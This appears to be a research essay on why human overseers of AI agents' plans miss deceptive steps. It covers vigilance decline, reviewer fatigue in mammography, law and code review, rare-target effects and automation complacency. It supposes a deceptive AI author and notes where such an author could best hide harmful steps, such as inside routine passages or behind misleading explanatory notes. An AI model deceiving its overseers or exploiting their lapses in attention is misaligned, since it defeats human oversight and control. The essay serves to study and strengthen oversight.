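Lapses in attention limit what an adversarial instruction can do. Suppose an overseer late in the day takes in 70% of the steps and approves the rest without taking them in. With a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, the overseer flags 84% of the deceptive steps they take in, or 59% of all deceptive steps, along with 11% of honest ones. If a stern reminder then lowers c to −1, the overseer flags 68% of deceptive steps and 35% of honest ones. However suspicious the overseer becomes, they can't flag more than 70% of deceptive steps unless the reminder also restores their attention.

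### Why attention might fail

Researchers have offered many explanations of the decrement, and four of them lead to noticeably different expectations about a reader. The predictions below are inferences, since the theories come from experiments with clocks, lights and single characters:

| Explanation | How the reader would fail late in the day | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depleted resources | More misses, especially in difficult plans | Rest |
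| Mind-wandering | Misses of even obvious problems, especially in dull plans | More interest in the task, or more reason to do it well |
| Loss of the goal | Technical mistakes still caught, but no thought about whether the steps are true | A brief interruption that brings the goal back to mind |
| Strategic resting | Routine-looking steps skimmed, risky-looking ones read properly | Making it hard to guess which steps are safe to skim |

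People who do monitoring tasks such as watching a pointer report a high workload and feel stressed afterwards. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) call resource theory the dominant account. According to this theory, continuous attention uses up a limited mental resource that people then have to replenish. This fits Mackworth's results with half-hour rests well, but not his results with a telephone call and loudspeaker messages, where people recovered or held steady without any rest.

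Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) test this directly in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. They reason that feedback might make people try harder from the start but can't restore a resource that is running out. If depletion causes the decrement, performance should decline equally fast with and without feedback.

In their first experiment, 595 students watched for a zero among normal and backward Ds, each shown for 40 milliseconds. The task took nine minutes and had five blocks with ten-second breaks between them. During the breaks, about half the students learned how accurate they had just been. d′ fell by 0.17 per block without this feedback and by only 0.03 with it.

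Robison and colleagues replaced false-alarm rates of zero with 1%, so some of the measured loss could be the error that Thomson and colleagues warned about. But their estimates imply that false alarms rose very slightly in the group without feedback, and becoming stricter wouldn't cause that. Either way, the result is hard for resource theory to explain, because the hit rate also held up much better with feedback. But nine minutes is very short. An overseer has far more time over a day to become truly exhausted, and feedback may not help much with that.

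False feedback can help too. Robison and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people improved even though the feedback was unrelated to their performance. This suggests that feedback works partly by making people care about the task, rather than by teaching them what a target looks like.

Several theories assume that people's capacity for attention stays the same but that less of it goes to the task. In one, people gradually lose control over their attention, and it drifts to their own thoughts. In another, the opportunity-cost account, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about, and they give a dull task less attention as time goes on.

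In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students pressed a key for every digit except 3 for about ten minutes. When prompted at intervals, they rated their attention from 1 (completely on the task) to 5 (completely off it). Their accuracy score fell by 7% from the first third of the task to the last, while their mind-wandering ratings rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering rose more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the change in mind wandering and the change in accuracy.

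This supports the link but doesn't show which came first, because people may let their minds wander after they start doing badly. Mind-wandering ratings also stayed low, rising only from about 1.4 to 1.8. More motivated students had a smaller rise in mind-wandering, but their accuracy didn't reliably decline less, so an overseer who cares about the job may feel more attentive without catching much more.

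A reader can also lose sight of the goal while still reading attentively. Ariga and Lleras argued in 2011 that brief, rare breaks prevent the decline in performance because people drop the task's goal and then take it up again. An overseer is likely to lose the less familiar goal, and could slip from asking "Is this true?" to asking "Would this work?", which is what developers normally ask of a plan. An organisation could check for this by planting honest technical mistakes as well as deceptive steps. If overseers kept catching the mistakes but missed more and more of the deceptive steps, tiredness would be a poor explanation for the difference.

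Strategic resting means that people ease off deliberately to save effort. Broadbent mentions some early evidence that would fit. Deese found signs that watchers improve towards the end of a session, when they no longer have a reason to hold back. An experiment by Wilkinson fits less well. People watched for a flash of light, and in one condition a buzzer sounded every four seconds. The flash could come only right after a buzz, so they could safely relax in between. They caught as many flashes on average as people without the buzzer, but they started better and ended worse, so the frequent short rests evidently didn't prevent the decline.

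If overseers do rest strategically, a deceptive author would be safest putting a harmful step in the middle of a routine passage, among steps like those they have approved many times before.

These explanations are hard to separate because several can operate at once and cause the same decline. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people detect targets during a simulated driving task, and the results fitted a mixture of overload, boredom and opportunity costs. Klein and Feltmate see some truth in every theory, and Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single one accounts for the decrement. Still, the experiments with feedback and telephone calls suggest that people can recover, without rest, much of what they lose over minutes or a couple of hours.

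### How reading a plan differs from watching a clock

People watching Mackworth's pointer had less than a second to notice a double jump, whereas a step in a plan stays on the screen. This difference could greatly affect whether performance declines over time. Fraser asked people to watch for an unusually large circle in a series of circles. Their performance declined when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials for a dangerous reading that stayed until they reacted, and they were no slower at the end than at the beginning.

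In an experiment much like Fraser's, Adams found that longer or brighter signals didn't reliably reduce the decline, though Broadbent thinks large differences between people may have hidden an effect. In Mackworth's radar test, the signals lasted four seconds and performance still declined, perhaps because people had to search a whole screen and could look at each part only some of the time.

An overseer is also searching. Step 22 remains on the screen, but an overseer who read past it while distracted has no particular reason to go back. A permanent signal helps the overseer less than it helps someone who keeps scanning the same twenty dials, because the overseer reads each step once and moves on to the next plan.

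Speed is harder to compare. Parasuraman found lost sensitivity in tasks with an event at least every 2.5 seconds, and the overseer has 24 seconds per step. But a step contains many words, and a single word, such as "administrator", may reveal the deception. If each word counts as an event, events come faster in reading than in most vigilance tasks. Nobody has worked out whether steps or words are the right unit.

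Having no deadline probably helps. Gartenberg and colleagues gave 57 students a 40-minute task with pairs of coloured letters, in either a simultaneous or a successive version. The decline was steeper in one version than the other only when the researchers counted slow answers as wrong. Eye-tracking showed that the students took longer and longer to move from one letter to the next and then to respond. Some apparent failures to detect may therefore be slowness. An overseer could make up for this by taking 40 seconds over a step instead of 24, but not if they had to finish 40 plans by five o'clock.

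Plans also have meaning, unlike pointers and circles, so an interesting plan may hold a reader's attention better than a clock, at least until the reader has seen many similar plans. But judging meaning takes more work, and attention often declines more on harder tasks. In experiments that Broadbent describes, people listened to a stream of digits. Their performance declined little when they had to notice three identical digits in a row, but more when they had to notice an odd digit, then an even one, then another odd one. Comparing step 22 of a plan with a promise in step 4 is surely harder than noticing either pattern.

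The watchers in these experiments also knew exactly what to look for, which was a double jump of the pointer. They didn't have to consider whether anyone was deceiving them. An overseer has only a general idea of what a deceptive step might look like, and each one may be different. The clock test therefore measures how well people keep looking for a known target, which is probably easier than staying suspicious of an author.

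Finally, an inattentive overseer might skim the plans and get through them faster. Mackworth couldn't have observed this because a radar operator can't speed up the display. An organisation could look for it in its records by checking whether the time per step falls during the day while the plans stay equally difficult. Faster reading might just mean that the overseer has become familiar with the material, so the organisation would also need to check whether they were catching fewer seeded tests.

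## Fatigue in people who review documents for a living

People who review documents for a living know the work, often set their own pace, and have reasons to care about missing a problem, so their performance may not decline the way that of Mackworth's watchers did. When they do catch fewer problems late in a batch, the drop that people tend to call fatigue can have several causes. The reviewers may be tired, they may be alert but reading faster because too much is waiting, or their threshold for flagging a problem may have risen, so that they let pass a phrase they would have flagged that morning.

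Time stamps show how fast people read, and counts of correct and false flags help show whether their criterion for flagging has changed. To measure tiredness, researchers have to ask people how they feel or look for physical signs. For example, *Identifying and preventing fatigue in digital breast tomosynthesis* (2023) describes tracking the blinks of 45 breast screeners in reading sessions with and without breaks. Most studies of real review work measured only speed or flags. They provide good evidence that reviewers speed up and change their criterion, but much weaker evidence that tiredness makes them miss things.

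### The breast screening trial

The largest test comes from England, where two specialists check each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) for cancer. If readers get worse during a batch, two people who read it in the same order will both be at their worst for the same women. Reading it in opposite orders should help them find more cancers between them, because one of them will be fresh for every woman. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* set out a randomised trial of this idea, which ran for a year at 46 screening centres and included more than a million women.

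Reversing the order had no effect. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the researchers had found no decline in accuracy over a batch. But the median batch covered only 35 women, which takes about 40 minutes at the readers' average pace of 69 seconds each. That is too short to show whether accuracy declines over a whole day's work.

In 2024, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues returned to the trial's data in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*. Many of the 360 readers had read several batches in a row, so the researchers could follow them through up to 200 women's cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. This took most readers over two hours.

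| Women read since the last break | Share recalled for further tests | Average time per woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

By the end, readers spent a quarter less time on each woman and recalled 30% fewer women. Only about 1 woman in 100 had cancer, so nearly all the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms. The share of cancers they caught didn't change detectably.

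Readers who went through the same batch in opposite orders both called back fewer women as they went on, so the decline doesn't seem to be due to easier cases at the end of the batch. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length, so it wasn't just due to fast readers taking fewer breaks.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved with time on task. They suggest that readers raised their criterion and stopped searching each image sooner, while their d′ stayed the same. If that is right, readers should also have missed a few more cancers. Over the first 30 cases of the working day, they wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women. After 90 cases, they wrongly recalled 3.5%. Suppose a reader starts out catching 80% of cancers, which is an invented figure:

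d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.047) = 0.84 + 1.68 = 2.52

Later z(H) = d′ + z(0.035) = 2.52 − 1.81 = 0.71, so H = 76%

A fall from 80% to 76% is hard to detect even in a study of this size. The researchers estimated how the odds of finding a cancer changed with each additional five women. Compounded over 200 women, their estimate is about 8% fewer cancers found, with a confidence interval from about 21% fewer to about 3% more. The study is therefore strong evidence against a collapse in detection, but it can't rule out the modest loss that a stricter criterion would cause.

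An earlier Norwegian study, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, did find a small drop in cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases that 148 radiologists read after a break, cancers found fell by 0.2 per thousand women and false alarms fell by 10, or one fewer cancer found for every 50 false alarms avoided. Faster reading explained an estimated 17% of the drop in cancers found. The researchers couldn't rule out that radiologists had put difficult cases aside for later, something the English trial's software could detect.

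Breaks partly reversed the change in England. Readers recalled about 4.7% of women after a break of at least 20 minutes and about 5% after one of at least eight hours. They may have recovered from tiredness or returned to a more cautious criterion each time they resumed. The researchers didn't measure how tired the readers felt, so their data can't separate these explanations.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that only four of several hundred earlier studies of the vigilance decrement looked at real work. One was the Norwegian study. Another, the wartime study of radar operators, found a decline, but a later study of 16 radar operators found none. In the fourth, airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes, though screeners did get worse over time when bags came quickly.

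### What carries over from images to text

A mammogram, like a plan, stays on the screen, so its reader can take time over it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think this may help explain why the readers they studied sustained their performance better than people in vigilance experiments. Overseers may do so too, at least if the queue gives them enough time. The rise in criterion could easily occur in overseers as well, since it doesn't depend on looking at images.

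Speeding up is probably more dangerous with text than with images. Experienced readers can sense that an image contains something abnormal within a quarter of a second, which helps them search the most important areas first, but nobody can take in a 30-step plan at a glance. If an overseer spends a quarter less time on a plan, some steps will get little attention, and the harmful step may be one of them.

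Mammogram readers also have far more practice with cancers than overseers have with deceptive plans. Each reader has to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and about 50 of those will show or precede a cancer. An overseer may never have knowingly seen a deceptive plan, which, unlike a tumour, is designed to look harmless.

Proofreading at least involves text, but proofreaders look mainly for errors that are visible in the wording, and a deceptive step can be well written. Lawyers and programmers are better comparisons because they have to judge what a document means or what code will do.

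### Lawyers who disagree about the same documents

In American lawsuits and merger inquiries, lawyers often have to search huge collections for documents requested by the other side or the government. When the telecoms company Verizon was acquiring MCI, 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million items for a Department of Justice inquiry. The work went on 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. If long hours make document review worse, a review like this seems a likely place to see the effect.

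In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams of five experienced reviewers reread 5,000 documents that attorneys had reviewed about two years earlier. The attorneys had marked 9.8% of these as relevant, while Team A marked 24.2% and Team B marked 28.8%. After a senior Verizon lawyer settled the teams' disagreements, their joint figure was 19%, about twice the original.

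The two later teams also disagreed with each other about 1,487 of the 5,000 documents, so reviewers can evidently reach different answers without working long days for four months. They agreed on 70%, while two teams marking documents at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 61%. Roitblat and colleagues didn't relate decisions to how long anyone had been working, so their results can't show whether the original attorneys got worse as the review went on.

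The teams seem to have marked different amounts partly because they differed in how much evidence they required before marking a document (their criterion). OrcaTec (2011), the blog of Roitblat's company, explains such decisions with signal detection theory. But without an agreed set of right answers, nobody can calculate a team's sensitivity (d′) or criterion (c), or tell which team was most accurate.

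Better evidence of change over time comes from a billion-dollar Irish lawsuit. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues observed experienced barristers reviewing batches of documents. Software sent them the documents most likely to be relevant first, so they should have found fewer relevant documents in later batches. In one group of four, three barristers did, and each eventually marked only 3% of a batch as relevant. When the last of the three reached that point, the fourth was still marking 87%.

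The fourth barrister had gradually adopted a broader idea of relevance than the one in the briefing notes, although the notes were available throughout. Harbison and colleagues repeatedly saw similar shifts with different people and categories of document. Some reviewers came to apply a broader idea of relevance than their partners did, and others a narrower one. In some cases, reviewers had lost track of what they were meant to be looking for.

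This looks more like losing sight of the goal while continuing to work hard than the uniform shift towards strictness that vigilance experiments usually find. Tiredness doesn't explain it well either. An overseer could drift in a similar way, for example by learning to associate deception with clumsy wording, then flagging clumsily worded plans and approving well-worded ones. An organisation that only counted flags might think the overseer was still alert, because it would still be flagging plans.

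Pairs of barristers who worked on the same category agreed on between 56% and 97% of their shared documents. For some categories, their disagreements were fundamental and not just about borderline cases. The barristers had a written definition of "relevant", so overseers who are told only to look for signs of deception might disagree even more.

### Length and speed in code review

Programmers commonly review one another's changes before adding them to a shared program. They are usually advised to stop after about an hour, and much of that advice comes from a study at the technology company Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months, ending in 2006. It recommends reading no more than 400 lines at a time, no faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, and for less than 60 minutes.

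The analysts calculated the one-hour limit by dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour. They didn't show that developers began to miss more after an hour, so the limit isn't evidence of fatigue. They also worked for Smart Bear, which sold the review software that Cisco was using.

The evidence for the other two limits is that developers found fewer defects per 1,000 lines in long or fast reviews. This can happen without any tiredness:

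defects per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

The Cisco developers found about 15 defects an hour, and more only when they had fewer than 150 lines to review. At that rate, someone who reads 200 lines an hour finds 75 defects per 1,000 lines, while someone who reads 1,000 lines an hour finds 15 because they spend less time on each line. The defect counts are also less reliable than the number of reviews suggests, because they came from a sample of 300, according to Conley's blog summary of the study.

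There is better evidence that review speed matters. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two data sets of 371 and 246 programs. After allowing for differences in developers' ability, they found that review speed still affected the share of defects removed. Reviewers who covered 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. Even at this careful pace, they missed about a third of the defects in designs, which are more like plans than code is.

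Cisco's data give another reason to be careful about judging reviewers by what they find. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewer, who then found hardly any defects. After reading 300 of these reviews, the analysts concluded that the authors had mostly caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. They rejected the idea that the notes had lulled reviewers into checking only what the author pointed out, because reviewers still argued with the notes and looked elsewhere in the code. This is reassuring about colleagues who want their mistakes found, but a deceptive author would write notes to keep problems from being found.

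### The end of the list

Reviewers also pay less attention to whatever comes last. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review five short files of code. The first and last files each contained a bug, but the researchers didn't tell participants that there were any bugs. They swapped these two files for about half the participants.

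| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A condition that left out one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the first bug was statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they probably missed more in the last file partly because they spent less time looking at it. They reviewed only five files of about 50 lines each, so they are unlikely to have become very tired. Most said that a bug's position hadn't affected whether they found it, which suggests that people are poor judges of how they divide their attention.

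Time on screen doesn't show that anyone was reading, either. A reviewer's eyes can pass over a page while their thoughts are elsewhere, and the log would look the same as if they had read carefully. In the mind-wandering study with digits, students had to respond to nearly every digit, so a lapse soon showed in their errors. But someone reading a long plan may do nothing except scroll for minutes at a time. To find out how often reviewers' minds wander, researchers would need to interrupt people during real reviews and ask what they were thinking about.

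The effect of position is much harder to see in records of real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 sets of changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They counted a bug as escaping review if the next change to the same file was a bug fix. By this measure, bugs escaped in 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed 30th. Position may not explain even this small difference, because only a very large set of changes has a 30th file, and such sets may be riskier for other reasons.

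The length of a set had a clearer effect. Each additional file reduced the odds that reviewers would comment on any given file by about 8.7%. But comments are a doubtful measure of attention. Files with bugs that reviewers missed had received slightly more comments than the others, perhaps because reviewers could tell those files were difficult without finding what was wrong.

### Reviewing code that AI has written

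AI agents can produce code faster than people can read it, so the people who review that code may be a good guide to how overseers will fare. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Smaller groups were asked how reviewing had changed since AI-written code arrived. Of the 322 people who answered the questions about tiredness and patience, 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before (24% disagreed), and 53% felt they had less patience and focus (19% disagreed).

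This survey is about as close as the evidence on code review comes to measuring tiredness directly. But the developers were comparing their present feelings with what they remembered. Only 9% of the people emailed gave usable answers, and those who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to reply. The survey also didn't test whether drained reviewers miss more bugs.

Of the developers surveyed, 42% felt more pressure to review quickly than before, while 13% felt less. 60% saw overly large changes more often, and nearly half said they more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". The median respondent spent only 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, so an overseer who reads plans all day could have a harder time.

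Reviewers used to save effort by reading a reliable colleague's code less closely. AI has made this less useful, because they now often can't tell how much of the code the colleague has checked. One interviewee felt that every change needed the scrutiny they would give an intern's work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from what practitioners have written online, proposes that scepticism towards AI code makes people review it more deeply but less efficiently. It also proposes that people lose motivation as reviewing takes up more of their time. If both are true, an adversarial instruction could undermine itself, because overseers would read each plan more carefully, fall behind, and then rush or stop caring. These hypotheses are based on opinions, and nobody has measured the whole sequence.

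Reviewers of AI-written code seem to become more lenient over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents on GitHub during a seven-month period. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

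Exhaustion is an unlikely cause, since the median reviewer did only 17 of these reviews. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think people mostly got used to approving AI-written code and inspected it less. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely, and so wouldn't have commented less.

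That argument is weak, because better code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on, and the AI agents were updated during those months. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. This is some evidence against better code as the explanation, but each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Without knowing how many faulty changes reviewers approved, we can't tell whether they had become careless or had correctly learned that most of the code was fine.

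## Why suspicion fades when deception is rare

Overseers who read AI plans may become more lenient with experience, as reviewers of AI-written code on GitHub seem to have done. If nearly every plan turns out to be honest, they will reasonably come to expect honesty, which makes them more likely to approve the rare deceptive plan.

### Missing what seldom appears

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) report in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in X-rayed luggage and cancers in mammograms.

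Rarity can cause people to miss targets even when the image stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the image stays in view in medical screening but did not in the older vigilance experiments.

Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested experienced mammogram readers during real clinical work, where cancers are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the readers missed 30% of the cancers there but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancers were common, so harder cases can't explain the difference.

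*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each set searches in which about half the displays had a target against searches in which fewer did, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't reliably differ. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but the figure of 1.8 may be too high, since smaller studies tended to find larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include.

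If this carries over to plans, an overseer who has read hundreds of honest plans can still tell a deceptive one from an honest one, but needs more evidence before flagging it. They may also stop looking sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert distinguish between how much evidence people need to call something a target and how long they search before giving up, and both change when targets are rare. An overseer might therefore read "assign the billing role" as loose wording, or look up one permission and skip the other three. Stopping early could do more harm with plans than with pictures, because much of the evidence about a plan is in records the overseer has to open.

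An overseer who finds plenty of ordinary faults may still miss deception. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

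Claude Code's users refuse 39% of the plans they see, but if they refuse almost all of those because of poor design or misunderstanding, deception could still be rare, like the rarest items in the game. Particular kinds of deception, such as a misdescribed permission, would be rarer still. Players may also have missed the rarest items because they had hardly ever seen them, and overseers may miss deceptive plans for the same reason.

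### Matching reports to the number of targets

Researchers had noticed decades earlier that people adjust how often they report a target based on how often targets occur. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, people made more correct reports and more false alarms, as they would if they were more willing to report one.

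Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, suggest that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. This has a simple consequence:

number of reports = hits + false alarms

number of targets = hits + misses

If people's misses equal their false alarms, they report exactly as many targets as there are. This is a form of probability matching, in which people choose an answer about as often as it is correct.

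Matching sounds sensible, but it leads to many misses when targets are rare. Take the capable overseer with a d′ of 2. If half of all plans are deceptive, matching puts c at 0, and the overseer catches 84% of the deceptive plans. If 1 plan in 100 is deceptive, matching requires a c of about 1.46:

misses = 0.01 × Φ(1.46 − 1) ≈ 0.0068

false alarms = 0.99 × Φ(−1.46 − 1) ≈ 0.0068

The overseer now flags 1 plan in 100, which is the right number, but catches only 32% of the deceptive ones. This failure isn't visible from the number of flagged plans alone.

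In an experiment, Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed more targets than they really had. People then found more of the rare targets but also made more false alarms. This fits the idea that they were balancing misses against false alarms, although being told about misses might make anyone more cautious.

### How much fading is reasonable

A higher criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. The overseer should flag a plan if approving it has a higher expected cost than flagging it, which depends on how likely the plan is to be deceptive and how much each kind of error costs. The best threshold satisfies:

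ln β = c · d′

β = odds against deception × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

β is how many times more common the evidence must be among deceptive plans than among honest ones before a flag is worthwhile. The logarithm comes from the shape of the two bell curves. At a distance c above the point midway between them, the evidence is e^(c·d′) times as common among deceptive plans. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the formula.

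Suppose 1 plan in 100 is deceptive, so the odds against deception are 99 to 1. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, β is 99 and its logarithm is about 4.6. An overseer with a d′ of 2 should then use a c of 2.3, and would catch only about 10% of deceptive plans. Matching would make the overseer too suspicious here, but it would be the best policy if a miss were about five times as bad as a false alarm.

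Under the formula, a neutral criterion makes sense only when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If c is 0, then ln β is 0 and β is 1, whatever the overseer's d′.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best c if d′ = 2 | Deceptive plans flagged | Honest plans flagged | Best policy if d′ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | Approve practically everything |
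| 20 times | 0.8 | 58% | 4% | Approve practically everything |
| 99 times | 0 | 84% | 16% | Use a neutral criterion |
| 1,000 times | −1.2 | 98% | 56% | Flag practically everything |

For someone who can barely tell deceptive plans from honest ones, the best policy jumps from approving nearly everything to flagging nearly everything as misses become more harmful. Their judgement adds little in either case. For example, the judge whom a warning moved to a neutral criterion had 54% hits and 46% false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 plans were deceptive, this judge would flag 54 of them along with 4,554 honest plans. Only about 1.2% of the flagged plans would be deceptive, compared with 1% of all plans. An overseer who investigated these flags every day would rarely find deception and might understandably lose interest.

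High stakes can still justify more suspicion than people are likely to maintain. Clearing 99 false alarms at ten minutes each takes 16.5 hours, which is justified only if the deception being sought is serious. An overseer should investigate on much weaker evidence when deception would be serious than when it would be minor. An expectation of honesty formed mostly from routine plans could easily make the overseer require stronger evidence for every plan.

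The overseer's own record can also make deception look rarer than it is. Suppose they have read 300 plans, investigated every flag properly and never found deception. If they would have caught every deceptive plan, they could be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. But if they catch only 10% of deceptive plans, the same clean record is compatible with a share of up to about 10%:

highest plausible share ≈ 3 ÷ (plans read × hit rate)

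Raising the criterion lowers the hit rate, so the overseer finds even less deception and may conclude that it is rarer still. Each step seems reasonable if they treat every plan they approved as honest. The record is also weak evidence about a new model, which may behave differently from the one that wrote those 300 plans.

### When people see more threats as threats become rare

Rarity sometimes has the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were ones other people had rated unethical. For half the students, that share then fell in steps to about 4%.

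Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it relieves itching. Students who kept seeing unethical proposals at the original rate didn't change. In another experiment, students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, the students began to judge milder faces as threatening.

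The effect was hard to prevent. In experiments with dots ranging from purple to blue, people called more of the purplish dots blue as blue ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two further experiments that replicated the shift with colours. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 paper, cites other findings that the effect depends on social context, so it may be less general than the first results suggested.

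The ethics board task is more like plan review than searches for letters or weapons are, because the students read text at their own pace and approved or rejected it. If overseers behaved like those students, they would grow more suspicious after a long run of honest plans and might start to treat clumsy wording as a sign of deception.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that whether people become more or less willing to report something as it gets rarer depends largely on feedback. They showed people coloured dots and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. People who were told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call a dot blue, while those who weren't told became more willing. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed in either case.

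Lyu and colleagues think people attend to different information depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they can still notice that they are saying "blue" less often, and may wrongly conclude that they have become too strict. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. This imbalance could be extreme in plan review. If 1 plan in 100 is deceptive, an overseer with a neutral criterion makes 99 false alarms for every miss, however good they are at the job.

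In other tasks, removing feedback has usually weakened the ordinary prevalence effect without clearly reversing it. According to a study that Lyu and colleagues cite, fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback and didn't shift without it. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with targets in either 80% or 20% of displays. With feedback, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Without it, their misses didn't reliably change, but they made more false alarms when targets were rare.

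Levari's effect is therefore most likely when people judge items one at a time, many items are ambiguous, problems become rarer, and nobody tells people whether they were right. Overseers might meet these conditions just after training. If half of the plans in a training course are deceptive and almost none of the real ones are, an overseer who gets no feedback could start to flag harmless plans. Participants in the experiments also judged every item against a named category. An overseer in the truth-default isn't asking whether plans are deceptive, so they aren't applying a concept of deception that could expand.

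Over months of ordinary work, the usual prevalence effect seems more likely. Overseers get feedback mainly on the plans they flag, because someone looks into those and usually finds an innocent explanation. They therefore learn about most of their false alarms but few of their misses, which should lead them to raise their criterion for flagging a plan. This is an inference from the explanation given by Lyu and colleagues, who note that nobody knows how incomplete feedback affects people. Most overseers probably get incomplete feedback.

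Strictness can also outlast the feedback that caused it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who began with feedback tended to stay strict after it stopped. An organisation might therefore not restore overseers' suspicion if it just stops telling them about their false alarms. Telling them to expect more deception might not be enough either, because expectations from instructions and from experience affect search differently, as *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes.

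### Complacency about automated systems

People who have worked with a reliable automated system may also stop checking it, which psychologists call complacency. Complacency reduces the evidence people have, whereas a strict criterion changes what they do with it. A complacent overseer doesn't look up the billing role. One with a strict criterion looks it up and sees that it allows more than the plan suggests, but decides that the author was probably just careless.

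In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested complacency by having people watch an automated system for failures while doing other tasks by hand. People caught far fewer failures when the system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability kept changing. They didn't have this problem when watching the system was their only task. An overseer with a long queue may therefore be at more risk than one with a single plan to read, even if both trust the agent equally.

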